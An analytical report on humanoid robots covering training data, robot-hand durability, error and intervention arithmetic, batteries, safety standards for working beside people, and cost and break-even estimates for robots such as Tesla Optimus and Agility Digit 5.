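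The possible amount of data is enormous. If each robot practised 20 hours a day, the fleet would produce

- 10,000 robots × 20 hours × 365 days = 73 million hours a year
- 20,000 robots × 20 hours × 365 days = 146 million hours a year

At these rates, Tesla would reach Goldberg's 876 million hours in 6 to 12 years and pass Xiaomi's 100,000 hours in less than a day. Tesla's project would do more than any other announced project to test whether robots are limited mainly by a lack of data.

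It may achieve less, because the robots would have to withstand such a schedule, and Musk still lists durability among Optimus's unsolved problems. Practice in one building would also lack the variety that helped π0.7, unless Tesla keeps changing the objects and tasks.

Someone or something must also judge whether each attempt succeeded, and people could not watch 73 million hours a year. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's robot-planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, judged success from video correctly 82% of the time. At that accuracy, more than one label in six would be wrong. Sensors could do better on simple checks, such as whether a part has clicked into place.

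Tesla's Optimus robots cannot yet reliably choose their own movements. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that most of the robots are used for testing, training and data collection. Those working in Tesla's factories follow programs for specific tasks, in supervised areas. In October, Musk promised that within a month or two there would be a video of Optimus doing tasks that Tesla had not programmed in advance. A selected video would be much weaker evidence of this ability than a success rate.

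### How much do better language models help?

Better language models help a robot to understand what it should do, and help much less with the movement itself. The clearest evidence comes from an earlier model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5*. The company scored how far robots got through tasks, with 1 meaning complete:

| Test | Average progress |
|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.83 |
| New visual conditions | 0.81 |
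| New instructions | 0.76 |
| New tasks | 0.70 |
| New movements | 0.54 |

A change of scene made almost no difference to the score, and new wording made only a little. A network can draw on web images and text for both. The score fell most when the robot had to make new movements, which web data hardly covers.

Knowledge from the web can also reach a robot through pictures. Before some movements, π0.7 uses an image-generating model to draw what the scene should look like a few seconds later, then generates movements to reach that state. These pictures helped it follow indirect requests, such as to pick up the object one would use to eat soup. They also helped it fold shirts with the unfamiliar arms, where a picture could show a suitable grip. Better image generators could therefore improve robots somewhat, even without new robot data.

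Planning benefits more directly. Google built ER 2 on one of its general Gemini models, and its job is to break a request into steps and pass each one to a VLA or another controller. Utomo reports how often this worked with different ways of carrying out the steps:

| Who or what carried out the steps | ER 1.6 (April 2026) | ER 2 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A person driving a robot remotely | 64% | 74% |
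| A VLA on a real robot | 49% | 60% |
| A VLA in simulation | 37% | 43% |

Utomo emphasises the 14-point gap between the person and the VLA on a real robot, and concludes that people make up for vague instructions and failed grasps. But the system failed 26% of the time even with a person at the controls. If the operators rarely made mistakes, planning accounts for about two-thirds of the 40% failure rate with the VLA. Success with the VLA also rose by 11 points in about four months. Progress in language models may therefore carry over to robots quite quickly on long tasks that involve many decisions.

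A warehouse would gain less from this than a home would, because warehouse software already specifies which item goes into which tote. A robot at a picking or packing station therefore has little to plan. It has to grip the item, free it from its neighbours and put it down undamaged, thousands of times a day. Developers still depend mainly on recordings and practice with real objects to teach robots these skills.

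## Why do hands, joints and small error rates limit the working day?

A robot that makes a thousand picks an hour can fail several times a shift, even if it almost never fails on any one pick. Someone then has to restart it or pick up what it dropped, so frequent failures use up the labour the robot was supposed to save. Fingers and gears also wear out, and batteries run down. In October 2026, Tesla named the hand as the main hardware problem in its Optimus humanoid.

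### How small error rates add up

If a task has *n* steps and each succeeds with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ:

| Success per step | Ten-step task | Fifty-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

This assumes that one failed step ruins the task, which is too pessimistic for a robot that can detect a mistake and try again. If second attempts worked as often as first ones, allowing one retry would raise the success rate per step from 99% to 99.99%, and the ten-step task would succeed 99.9% of the time. In practice the gain is smaller, because a box that was too slippery to grip on the first attempt is usually still too slippery on the second.

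Robots also can't retry after some failures, such as dropping an item on the floor. Amazon's stowing machines have a 5% defect rate, or about 13 defects an hour per machine, and most of these defects rule out a retry.

The usual measure of how often a robot needs help is the mean time between interventions:

*U* = operating hours ÷ interventions = 1 / (*r* × *f*)

where *r* is the number of picks an hour and *f* is the share of picks that end with a person stepping in. A robot making 1,000 picks an hour with 99.9% success needs help about once an hour if it can't fix its own failures.

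The same arithmetic applies to Figure's goals at BMW of 99% accuracy and no interventions in a shift. At the robot's average of about 720 parts in ten hours, 99% accuracy would mean about seven misplaced parts. The robot could meet both goals only by correcting nearly all of those mistakes itself. Even at 99.9% accuracy, only about half of its shifts would be error-free.

### How many robots can one person look after?

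A robot's availability depends on how long it runs between stops and how long each stop lasts:

*A* = *U* / (*U* + *D*)

where *D* is the average length of a stop, including the wait for someone to arrive. A robot that stops once an hour for five minutes is available 60/65 of the time, or 92%.

The attendant's time sets a second limit. If each stop takes *R* minutes of hands-on work, one person can look after at most 1 + *U*/*R* robots:

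| Time between interventions | 1 minute to fix | 5 minutes to fix | 30 minutes to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 hour | 61 | 13 | 3 |
| 8 hours | 481 | 97 | 17 |

No manager could run a site at these limits, because robots sometimes stop at the same time and have to wait. Queueing theory gives a more realistic answer. If stops come at random and repair times vary randomly around their average, the availability of *N* robots sharing one attendant is

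*A* = (1 − *P*₀) × *U* / (*N* × *R*)

where *P*₀ is the share of time in which no robot needs help. For robots that stop once an hour and take five minutes to fix, the results are:

| Robots per attendant | Attendant busy | Each robot available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 92% |
| 4 | 30% | 90% |
| 8 | 58% | 87% |
| 13 | 85% | 78% |

Eight robots per person is therefore reasonable in this example, and thirteen is too many. Halving the repair time helps the attendant as much as halving the number of failures. This is one reason to use remote operators, who can get a stalled robot working again in seconds without crossing the building.

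A remote operator can't help with a robot that has fallen over. On Tesla's earnings call in July, Elon Musk said that if a 70-kilogram Optimus breaks down, "you've got to carry it out like a body", because it has no wheels (Tesla (2026)). Lifting that much safely requires at least two people or a hoist, so a fault like this takes up far more of the attendants' time than a dropped parcel.

### How robot hands work

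A many-fingered hand has to fit motors, gears, wires and sensors into a very small space. There are several ways to drive it:

- **Tendons:** Motors in the forearm pull cables that run through the wrist to the fingers. The fingers can be slim and strong, but the cables rub, stretch and eventually fray. A stretched cable also leaves the finger in a slightly different position from the one the software expects.
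- **Motors in the fingers:** These control each joint directly. However, they have to be tiny, so they produce little force without very small gears, which a knock can damage.
- **Motors in the palm:** Gears or rigid links carry the movement to the fingers. They stretch less than cables but take up room, so designers often use one motor for several joints.

The forces inside a hand are much larger than the forces on the object. Suppose a finger presses with 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water, at a point 8 centimetres from the knuckle. If the tendon passes 1 centimetre from the knuckle's axis, it must pull with 80 newtons. A robot making 1,000 picks an hour for 20 hours a day would repeat that pull 600,000 times a month.

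More joints give a hand more ways to fail. If the hand stops working when any joint fails, and failures are random, its average time between failures is

*T*(hand) = *T*(joint) / number of joints

If each joint lasts 20,000 hours on average, a hand with 22 joints would fail about every 900 hours, and one with 13 about every 1,500 hours.

Tesla has chosen the more complex design. It doubled the hand's degrees of freedom from 11 to 22 in 2024 and developed a tendon-like drive with the motors in the forearm (박, 2026, *테슬라 로봇 손, 시계 조립하고 산딸기도 살며시*). Tesla also patented a finger joint with surfaces that roll against each other, which should reduce wear. That design fell short, and the news site Teslarati guesses that the problem was durability, grip or precision.

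#### Touch sensors and soft skin

Touch sensors work best near the surface of a finger, where they are also easiest to damage. A soft covering helps the finger grip objects without crushing them, but cardboard and sharp edges wear it away. Repeated squeezing can also change how the covering transmits pressure, making a sensor's readings drift before the sensor fails.

Some robot hands contain a lot of delicate equipment. 박 describes one from the Singaporean company Sharpa with a miniature camera and more than 1,000 touch-sensing points in each fingertip. The suction cups on many warehouse arms wear out too, but they are cheap rubber parts that a worker can replace quickly.

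### What Tesla has said about Optimus

On Tesla's earnings call in October 2026, an analyst asked which parts of Optimus were still changing. One of Tesla's engineers answered that the hand was among the most difficult pieces of hardware and that the company was not yet sure its custom gears were reliable, according to Lambert. Musk agreed that the hand was the main issue. The fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects yet survive constant wear, and they can't heal as human skin does.

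According to Lambert's paraphrase, Musk also said that Tesla had to make sure the robot would not wear out after a month of use. He was describing a failure that Tesla wants to avoid, not a measured lifetime.

The time needed to replace a part can matter as much as how long the part lasts. If hands lasted one month, about 33 robots in a fleet of 1,000 would fail every day. If a technician could fit a new hand in an hour, each robot would lose less than 0.2% of its working time, and the main burden would be the cost of spare hands and about four technicians' work a day. If each robot instead had to spend three days in a workshop, about 9% of the fleet would be out of service at any time.

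More detail comes from unnamed people familiar with the project, whom The Information interviewed for *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins*. Gil (2026), in *Tesla Wants to Build 20,000 Optimus Robots a Week*, summarises their account:

- The hands are not durable enough for sustained use, and some touch sensors are unreliable.
- Each hand and forearm has more than 100 screws and other small parts that workers assemble manually.
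- Machines on the production line, including those for hands and joints, don't always align parts precisely, so more finished robots need repairs.

Tesla did not immediately respond to Gil's request for comment. But the engineer's statement a month later supports the account of the hands and adds the problem with the gears, so the overall account is credible even though the sources are anonymous.

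Tesla plans to address the sensor failures with a replaceable "sensing glove" on next year's model. The glove contains the touch sensors, so a technician could change it without replacing the whole hand. Changing the glove would not fix a worn tendon or gear underneath.

### Boston Dynamics' four-fingered hand

Boston Dynamics has instead simplified the hand. In October 2026, it showed a new hand for its Atlas humanoid, with three fingers, a thumb and 13 degrees of freedom. The company left out the little finger to make the hand simpler, more modular and more reliable, and designed it for mass production, according to Губайловский in *Компания Boston Dynamics показала новую конструкцию руки робота-гуманоида*. Its engineers first tried working with four digits themselves, Фокин (2026) reports in *Робот Atlas остался без мизинца*.

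The hand can still do fairly delicate work. In the company's demonstration, it drilled a hole in wood and tightened a nut with its fingertips (김, 2026, *드릴로 구멍 뚫고 너트 조이고*). But a demonstration like this doesn't show how many nuts the hand could tighten before something broke.

Alberto Rodriguez, director of robot behaviour at Boston Dynamics, calls hands "a ruthless design trade-off" and says that many current designs give up reliability and ease of manufacture. Lee (2026), in *How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control*, quotes this from the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. According to the magazine, hands that fit everything into a human-sized shape are, for now, good only for research and demonstrations. Rodriguez has a product to promote, but Tesla's difficulties support the point.

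Most applications still use simple two-jaw grippers, which avoid much of the problem but make a robot less general, and this weakens the reason for buying a humanoid.

### The load on legs and gearboxes

Legs have fewer joints than hands but carry much larger loads. A 70-kilogram robot weighs about 690 newtons. If it stands on one leg with the knee bent, so that its weight acts 15 centimetres from the knee's axis, the joint has to supply a torque of

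690 × 0.15 ≈ 100 newton-metres

Carrying a 20-kilogram box raises the torque on the joint to about 130 newton-metres, and landing hard on one foot can raise it further. A small electric motor might produce 2 newton-metres, so it would need a gearbox with a ratio of about 50 to 1 just to hold the robot up without the box.

The gearbox creates another problem. Measured at the knee, the motor's resistance to sudden movement grows with the square of the gear ratio:

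*J*(knee) = *G*² × *J*(motor)

where *J* is the moment of inertia and *G* is the gear ratio. At 50 to 1, the motor resists a sudden bend 2,500 times as strongly as it would without gears. When the foot hits the floor, the knee therefore can't give way quickly, and the gear teeth absorb much of the shock. A ratio of 10 to 1 would reduce the factor to 100, but the motor would have to produce five times as much torque, making it larger, heavier and hotter.

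A robot that walks for 10 hours a day at 100 steps a minute takes about 11 million steps a year with each leg, and the shocks from those steps add up. The robot also uses power to hold its knees bent while standing still, which heats the motors. A wheeled base avoids most of these loads.

Cables that bend with every movement are another weak point. Atlas's joints can now rotate all the way round, unlike those of the 2021 version, according to CBS News' *How Boston Dynamics upgraded the Atlas robot*. An ordinary cable through such a joint would twist until it broke, so the joint needs a different connection, which can also remove a part that wears out.

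### Batteries and the working day

A battery with energy *E* lasts *E*/*P* hours at average power *P*. Figure says that the 2.3-kilowatt-hour battery in its Figure 03 lasts about five hours at peak performance, which implies an average of 460 watts. It also says that the robot charges at 2 kilowatts by standing on a wireless pad. A full charge would then take at least 1.15 hours, so the robot could work for at most

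5 / (5 + 1.15) = 81% of the day

or about 19.5 hours. The true figure would be somewhat lower because batteries charge more slowly as they fill up.

Swapping batteries loses less working time than stopping to recharge. Boston Dynamics says Atlas runs for about four hours per battery and can change its own battery in about three minutes, so swaps would take up only about 1% of its time. But the customer has to buy extra batteries and a charging station. The batteries also wear out. At nearly four full charges a day, a battery good for 1,000 charges would need replacing after about eight and a half months.

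Charging matters less than interventions. Suppose charging limits a robot to 81% of the day, and the robot works at 40% of human speed, stops once an hour for a five-minute repair, and shares an attendant with seven other robots. It can work for about 17 hours a day, which is equivalent to 6.7 hours of human work. Its share of the attendant's time is 3 hours, so it saves only 3.7 hours of human work a day.

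If the same robot needed help once every eight hours, one attendant could look after about 60 such robots, and each would save roughly 7 hours a day. Eliminating charging but leaving the interventions unchanged would raise the saving only from 3.7 to about 5.3 hours.

### Do new models fix the faults?

Robot makers reply that these are early faults and that frequent redesigns will remove them. Musk expects Tesla to solve the problems with Optimus's hardware, reliability and AI around the end of 2027.

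The best-documented redesign is of Figure's robot forearm. After the BMW project, Figure said the forearm was the part of Figure 02 that failed most often, because the wrist joints, wiring and electronics were packed tightly together and hard to cool. For Figure 03, it removed a circuit board and the cables that flexed with the wrist, and connected each wrist motor's controller directly to the main computer. The fix is plausible, but Figure has not published failure rates for the two models, so outsiders can't tell how well it worked.

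Tesla's record is less encouraging. In late 2025, Musk said that the hand and forearm were harder to develop than the rest of the robot, and a year later the hand was still the main problem. Tangermann (2026), in *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot*, also describes the problem as more than a year old. Each new hand has been more capable, but the extra joints and sensors add parts that can break.

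Lambert reported in September that Tesla does not intend to sell the current version, V3, and that the version it does sell will have to pass stricter tests of durability and reliability. At its shareholder meeting in December, Tesla described the robots from its Fremont production line as the first it would build to production quality, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉2026年股东大会* (2026). It still doesn't expect to deliver any to outside customers until around the end of 2027.

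All of this evidence comes from the makers or people close to them, and none from an independent laboratory that ran hands or legs until they failed. Testing for random faults need not take long. To show with 95% confidence that a hand averages at least 1,000 hours between failures, a laboratory needs a combined total of about 3,000 hours without a failure. Ten robots working 20 hours a day could complete that in 15 days.

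Wear takes longer to test, and adding robots doesn't shorten the test. If a tendon typically frays after 3,000 hours, ten thousand new robots could run for a month without showing the fault. Engineers can speed up the test with heavier loads or faster movements, but then they have to show that the part wears the same way it does in normal use. If Tesla settled on a final hand in mid-2027, the oldest hands, running 20 hours a day, would have at most about 3,600 hours of use by the end of the year. A customer who wanted two years of use on that schedule would need a hand that lasts 14,600 hours.

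## When can a humanoid work next to people?

The earliest likely date is 2027, when Agility plans to ship Digit 5, its first humanoid meant to work near people without a barrier. The international safety standard for such robots is still a draft, so nobody can certify a robot against it yet. Two-legged robots are also harder to make safe than the robot arms that factories have used for decades, because they fall over when someone switches them off.

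### Why cutting the power doesn't work

Pressing the emergency stop on an ordinary factory arm cuts the power and locks the brakes, so the arm stays where it is. Engineers call this a category 0 stop. A biped stays upright only because its motors constantly make small corrections, so the same stop makes it fall.

The energy of the fall is roughly

*E* = *m* × *g* × *h*

where *m* is the robot's mass, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²) and *h* is how far its centre of mass drops. For a 70-kilogram robot 1.7 metres tall, with its centre of mass halfway up, that is

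70 × 9.8 × 0.85 ≈ 580 joules

or about as much as a 20-kilogram box falling 3 metres from a shelf. If the robot toppled stiffly, like a pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres a second. Starting from a lean of 5 degrees, the fall would take little more than a second, which leaves a person beside it hardly any time to move. A real robot would probably crumple at the knees, and its joints would absorb some of the energy.

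Newer robots can be much heavier. Digit 5 weighs 129 kilograms and stands 1.81 metres tall, according to 凤凰网's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026). The same calculation gives about 1,140 joules, not counting any load the robot is carrying.

According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the company added an external safety controller to its early Digit robots, but they fell whenever they lost contact with it. Agility then put a separate safety computer on board, which can intervene if the main software makes a bad decision. It also added a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to rest without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

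A category 1 stop still depends on the motors, sensors and battery that keep the robot balanced. If a knee motor fails or a foot slips on spilled liquid, the robot may be unable to stop in a controlled way. The robot must also finish in a position it can hold without power, such as sitting.

### Fences, sensors and wheels

A fenced cell is the simplest protection, since a robot that falls inside it can't reach anyone. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, argues that customers can't put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs "a 10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls", according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). If those dimensions are in feet, 150 cells would cover 30,000 square feet, or 6% of a 500,000-square-foot warehouse. Many buildings could spare that much space. The walls cause a bigger problem by blocking aisles and keeping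 the robot at one station. A customer who wants to use it at three stations needs three cells or a fenced route between them.

Sensors can replace the fence by slowing or stopping the robot when a person approaches. The distance they have to monitor is roughly

*S* = *v* × (*t*₁ + *t*₂) + *d*

where *v* is the person's speed, *t*₁ is the time the robot takes to react, *t*₂ is the time it takes to stop, and *d* is how far it travels meanwhile. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres a second, and the robot reacts in 0.2 seconds, then takes one second and 0.7 metres to stop. The distance is 2.6 metres. Allowing for a fall after the stop would add roughly the robot's height, for a total of about 4.4 metres.

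Stopping the robot whenever someone comes near takes up no permanent floor space, but it reduces the robot's working time. In a three-metre aisle, anyone walking past would stop it. If 30 people an hour walked past and each stopped it for ten seconds, it would lose about 8% of its time.

Makers of small collaborative arms can instead limit the arm's force so that a collision does little harm. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, lists a technical report with methods for testing whether such arms stay within the allowed limits. Limiting arm force works poorly for a heavy biped, because the robot's weight can still injure someone if it falls on them.

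A wide wheeled base removes most of the danger of falling, but it needs fairly level floors and more room to turn, and it can't climb stairs. These limits matter little in most warehouses. Some wheeled robots balance on only two wheels, however, and would still fall if they lost power.

### What the rules demand

| Rule | Main demand | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, 2025 edition | Safe design of industrial robots and their installations | Published, voluntary |
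| ISO 25785-1 | Safe design of industrial robots that actively balance | Committee draft as of June 2026 |
| US General Duty Clause | Workplaces free of serious recognized hazards | In force |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Safety requirements that makers must meet before selling a machine | Applies from 20 January 2027 |

ISO took seven years to revise its robot safety standard, ISO 10218, according to Mehta (2025). The new edition includes rules for people and robots working together, but was written mainly with arms in mind. Part 1 treats the robot as an "incomplete machine" because the danger also depends on its tools, load and surroundings (ISO, 2025). Part 2 covers the finished installation. This approach suits an arm that will do one job for ten years. A general-purpose robot may need a new safety assessment for each new job, which would make reassigning it slower and more expensive.

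None of the older standards fits a balancing robot at an industrial site. According to the ISO proposal for a new standard, ISO 10218, which covers industrial robots, doesn't address the risks of a robot moving around. The standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that actively balance, and the standard for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites.

ISO 25785-1 should fill the gap. It covers robots on legs or wheels that could become unstable without power, in workplaces closed to the public. It excludes severe conditions, such as freezers, and robots whose travel is entirely under a person's remote control. The standard was a working draft in June 2025, and a year later ISO was circulating a committee draft for comment. A wider vote and final approval normally follow, so publication before late 2027 would be quick. Even then, Part 1 will cover only the robot. ISO plans a separate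 Part 2 for installing it at a site.

American workplace safety law applies to humanoids even without a standard for them. OSHA's *Laws and Regulations* sets out the General Duty Clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of serious recognized hazards. OSHA's technical chapter on robots is only guidance, but inspectors can use it to support citations under this clause and under the rules on machine guarding and hazardous energy, according to Orr & Reno's *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots*. An American employer could therefore legally use a humanoid without a fence today, but after an accident would have to defend that decision without a standard to cite.

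The EU places more of the burden on the maker. Its Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive and creates a high-risk category for some safety functions that use AI, according to AIplusInfo. Makers must have an outside body assess machines in this category. This could affect Digit 5, which uses AI to detect people. Agility plans to expand in Europe early in 2027, as the law takes effect. The category is aimed at systems with "self-evolving behaviour", so its scope may depend on whether regulators apply that term to a network that stops learning before it leaves the factory.

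DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1* shows that European standards bodies began work in January 2026 on adopting the ISO draft. If the European Commission later recognises the resulting standard under the regulation, makers will be able to show compliance more easily by following it.

### What the makers claim, and what they have certified

Agility has made the most detailed claims. It says Digit 5 will detect people nearby, stop or sit down to avoid a collision, and use lights and sounds to warn that it is about to move. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* that the safety company FORT Robotics will supply a portable stop control and sensors placed away from the robot. Such sensors could detect a person coming around a corner before Digit does.

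Agility calls this ability "cooperative safety". Agility's chief executive says in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* that it is a hard problem that "we have solved". But NVIDIA, which supplies the computer for detecting people, said in June 2026 that the two companies would still check Digit's safety software, AI and cybersecurity against several standards "before final third-party certification". OODA Loop's *Agility Robotics sharpens safety focus* reports that Agility had a working prototype by November 2025 and was aiming at that time for full commercial availability in early 2027. GXO's new sites will start with the older Digit 4 in early 2027, which suggests that Digit 5 won't be ready for them by then.

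An earlier version of Digit has passed an outside inspection for mechanical, electrical and other hazards. According to Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype*, a laboratory recognised by OSHA inspected the robot at a customer's e-commerce warehouse. Agility acknowledges that such inspections apply only to one site, and OSHA recognises the laboratory but does not approve the robot, so Agility overstates the result when it concludes that Digit is now "regulatory-approved". The inspection also doesn't show that Digit can work without a barrier, since every Digit Agility has deployed so far has worked behind one.

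Apptronik's chief executive describes Apollo as designed from the start for "thoughtful collaboration with people", but trials with GXO still have to validate the robot's safety and security, according to Robotics & Automation News. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) reports that Boston Dynamics is among the companies with large advance orders for robots meant to work beside people, and he expects humanoids to start leaving their cages within 18 months. The orders are evidence of demand, but they don't show whether the robots are safe.

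### Injuries and incidents

The best-known early death caused by a robot involved one doing warehouse work. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes the accident, which happened on 25 January 1979 at a Ford plant in Michigan where robots picked parts from shelves. The inventory system had a fault, and a worker, Robert Williams, climbed into the storage area to fetch parts by hand. One of the robots struck and killed him.

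Accidents like this are why the law requires employers to isolate a machine's power before anyone services it. Fences protect people while a robot works normally, but someone has to go inside the fence when it drops a tote or jams, so a robot that often needs help puts people in danger more often. A balancing robot must also sit down or hang from a support before anyone can safely switch it off.

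Little public information is available on the safety of humanoids. In a lawsuit filed in November 2025, Figure's former head of product safety alleged that the company's robots were strong enough to fracture a skull and that one had gashed a steel refrigerator door during a malfunction. Figure denied the allegations.

An absence of reported injuries would not prove much at this stage. If Agility's 65,000 operating hours had passed without an injury, the true rate could still be as high as one in about 22,000 hours, at 95% confidence. A fleet of 1,000 robots working 20 hours a day would accumulate 22,000 hours in just over a day. Barriers also protected people during Agility's operating hours, so those hours are even weaker evidence about safety in shared space.

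Erikk Cass of iMerit, which sells data services to AI developers, told Koetsier that humanoid makers are about a decade behind driverless-car companies in collecting and learning from rare failures. Cass has an interest in that conclusion, but the arithmetic also supports it.

### Robots on a network

A hacked robot can hurt people, and robots of the same model usually share security flaws. In September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth setup of several Unitree robots, including the G1 humanoid. The flaw let a nearby attacker take full control of a robot, which could then infect other robots within Bluetooth range.

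An attacker can interfere with a safety system without taking control of it, by blocking its signals. Anyone who jammed the link to the early Digit's external controller could have made the robot fall. A robot that stops safely when it loses the signal is much less dangerous, but an attacker could still halt a whole warehouse. Safety protocols for industrial networks mainly catch accidental errors, so makers also need encryption and a way to verify who is sending commands.

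*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published since 2021. Most focused on physical safety, and fewer covered cybersecurity or standards.

### Do humanoids need to leave the fence to spread?

Agility's co-founder Jonathan Hurst calls cooperative safety, the ability to work safely around people, "the critical unlock" for large-scale use of humanoids, according to The Robot Report. But Agility has a commercial interest in that claim. Amazon's robot fleet drives mostly on floors closed to people, which shows that robots can spread even when they are fenced off. GXO's two new Digit 4 sites are evidence of some demand for fenced humanoids.

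But Amazon designed its buildings around its robots, and the main reason to buy a humanoid is to avoid doing that. At a fenced station where goods always arrive in the same place, a humanoid competes with a fixed arm, which needs no legs and can't fall over. Fenced work could probably support thousands of humanoids, and perhaps tens of thousands. The much larger numbers in the rapid-conversion claim depend on robots that can move among the many small jobs people do now.

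A published standard would make it easier for customers and insurers to accept humanoids, but governments are already promoting them without one. China wants companies to be able to deploy humanoids on the scale of 10,000 units by the end of 2026, while its draft plan for at least 100 humanoid standards, including some on safety, runs to 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). Better AI could help robots notice people sooner and balance better, but it would do less to shorten the committee votes, site inspections and hours of supervised work that customers need before they remove safety fences.

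## Is a humanoid cheaper than a worker or a specialised machine?

Humanoids are usually not yet cheaper than workers or specialised machines. At the prices Agility has published for Digit 5, an American customer who bought the robot would save money only if it worked as fast as a person for more than 50 hours a week. A customer who leased it would need about 68 hours. A leased Digit working at 40% of human speed would lose money even if it ran day and night. For a single steady task, a specialised machine is probably much cheaper than a humanoid.

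### The cost of a human-equivalent hour

A slow robot needs more hours to do the same work, so its hourly price can be misleading. The cost of a human-equivalent hour is

*C* = (*K* + *M* + *P* + *S* + *E*) / (*H* × *A* × *s*)

The top line adds up a year's costs: capital (*K*, the price of the robot and its installation divided by its service life), maintenance (*M*), human support (*P*), software (*S*) and energy (*E*). *H* is the hours per year the customer schedules the robot to work, *A* is its availability and *s* is its speed compared with a person's.

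A robot rented at $20 an hour that works at 40% of human speed costs $20 / 0.4 = $50 for the work a person does in an hour, even if it never stops. If it is available for only 80% of the hours the customer pays for, the cost rises to $62.50.

Published estimates of a humanoid's hourly cost run from $2 to more than $35, largely because they include different parts of this formula. *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (Navin Chaddha and Minevich, 2026) explains that the $2 estimate, from the consultancy Roland Berger, covers running costs but not the robot itself. The bank JPMorgan estimates $10 to $12, but says it currently takes about two humanoids to match one worker, which would double the cost of the work. The figures above $35 come from reports on early industrial deployments.

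### What the robots cost

| Robot | Price | Other charges |
|---|---|---|
| Digit 5, leased | $8,500 a month | $25,000 for deployment |
| Digit 5, bought | $200,000 | $20,000 for deployment, $36,000 a year for software and maintenance |
| Unitree humanoids, 2025 average | about $24,000 | – |

Agility's stock-market filing gives illustrative prices for its Digit robot, according to *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026). Over an assumed life of five years, leasing costs a customer $535,000 and buying costs $400,000, though Agility will negotiate each contract separately. The filing also includes one actual order, for five robots at $210,000 each, according to *Agility Robotics* (Sankar, 2026), an analysis for the investment firm Dynamo.

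钛媒体's *Agility上市，人形机器人开始计算“转化率”* reports that Unitree sold 5,215 humanoids for 868 million yuan in 2025, an average of about 166,000 yuan each. Digit costs about eight times as much, but Unitree's humanoids are mostly small, and research and education brought in 73.6% of its humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025, compared with 9% from industry.

Parts make up much of Digit's price. The materials for the current Digit 4 cost $125,000, according to *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype* (Black, 2026). Sankar reports that Agility expects about $150,000 for Digit 5 at launch, with large reductions as production grows. Customers will pay roughly $100,000 a year, so a three-year contract would bring in more than twice the cost of Digit 4's materials, although Black sees a mismatch between that cost and the annual fee.

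### Which numbers matter most?

Suppose a customer buys a Digit 5 and schedules it for 5,000 hours a year, or about 96 a week. The robot and its deployment cost $44,000 a year over five years, and software and maintenance add $36,000. The technology blog Live in the Future estimates electricity at 50 cents an hour, which is probably too high and would add $2,500. If each attendant costs $30 an hour and looks after eight robots, attendants add $18,750 per robot. The total is $101,250 a year.

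At 90% availability and half of human speed, the cost per human-equivalent hour is

101,250 / (5,000 × 0.9 × 0.5) = $45

Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Change | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|
| None | $45 |
| Robot works at full human speed | $22.50 |
| Robot lasts 10 years | $35 |
| Robot costs $100,000 | $36 |
| Robot lasts 2.5 years | $65 |
| Each attendant looks after only two robots | $70 |
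| Robot works 2,000 hours a year | $98 |

Making the robot faster saves the most, because doubling its speed halves every part of the cost per human-equivalent hour. Halving the purchase price saves only a fifth. Even if the robot were free, the customer would still pay $27 per human-equivalent hour here for deployment, service and attendants.

Better AI could therefore cut costs a good deal by making robots faster and less dependent on help. But it can't add working hours at a warehouse that has no work at night. Chaddha and Minevich likewise say that software improves productivity, but that the cost of each robot hour falls only if the robot works more hours.

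### Where is break-even?

Agility compares Digit with an American worker who costs $30.50 an hour, including benefits. The table shows how many hours a week Digit 5 would have to work to match that cost, assuming no stoppages and no attendants paid by the customer:

| Speed compared with a person | Hours a week if bought | Hours a week if leased |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 68 |
| 70% | 73 | 97 |
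| 50% | 101 | 135 |
| 40% | 127 | 169 |

A week has only 168 hours. Rojas (2026), in *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor*, also calculates 68 hours for a leased robot working at human speed, and notes that Agility hasn't published how many totes Digit moves in an hour. Sankar uses a lower labour cost of $24 to $28 an hour, based on the official median wage. Using that cost would raise all of these hours.

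Agility nevertheless tells investors that Digit 5 can pay for itself in 1.1 years. Huxiu explains the calculation. A robot that replaces a person for 120 hours a week does about $190,000 worth of work a year, which Agility compares with the $200,000 purchase price. The calculation leaves out the deployment fee and the yearly charge for software and maintenance. With both included, payback takes

220,000 / (190,000 − 36,000) ≈ 1.4 years

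That payback is still quick, but it depends on the robot working at human speed. At 40% of human speed, the robot would do $76,000 worth of work a year, and payback would take five and a half years, longer than the robot's assumed life.

The plan also requires Digit to work for about 31,000 hours over five years. Live in the Future reports that Agility's target is at least 20,000 hours, which a robot on this schedule would reach after a little over three years.

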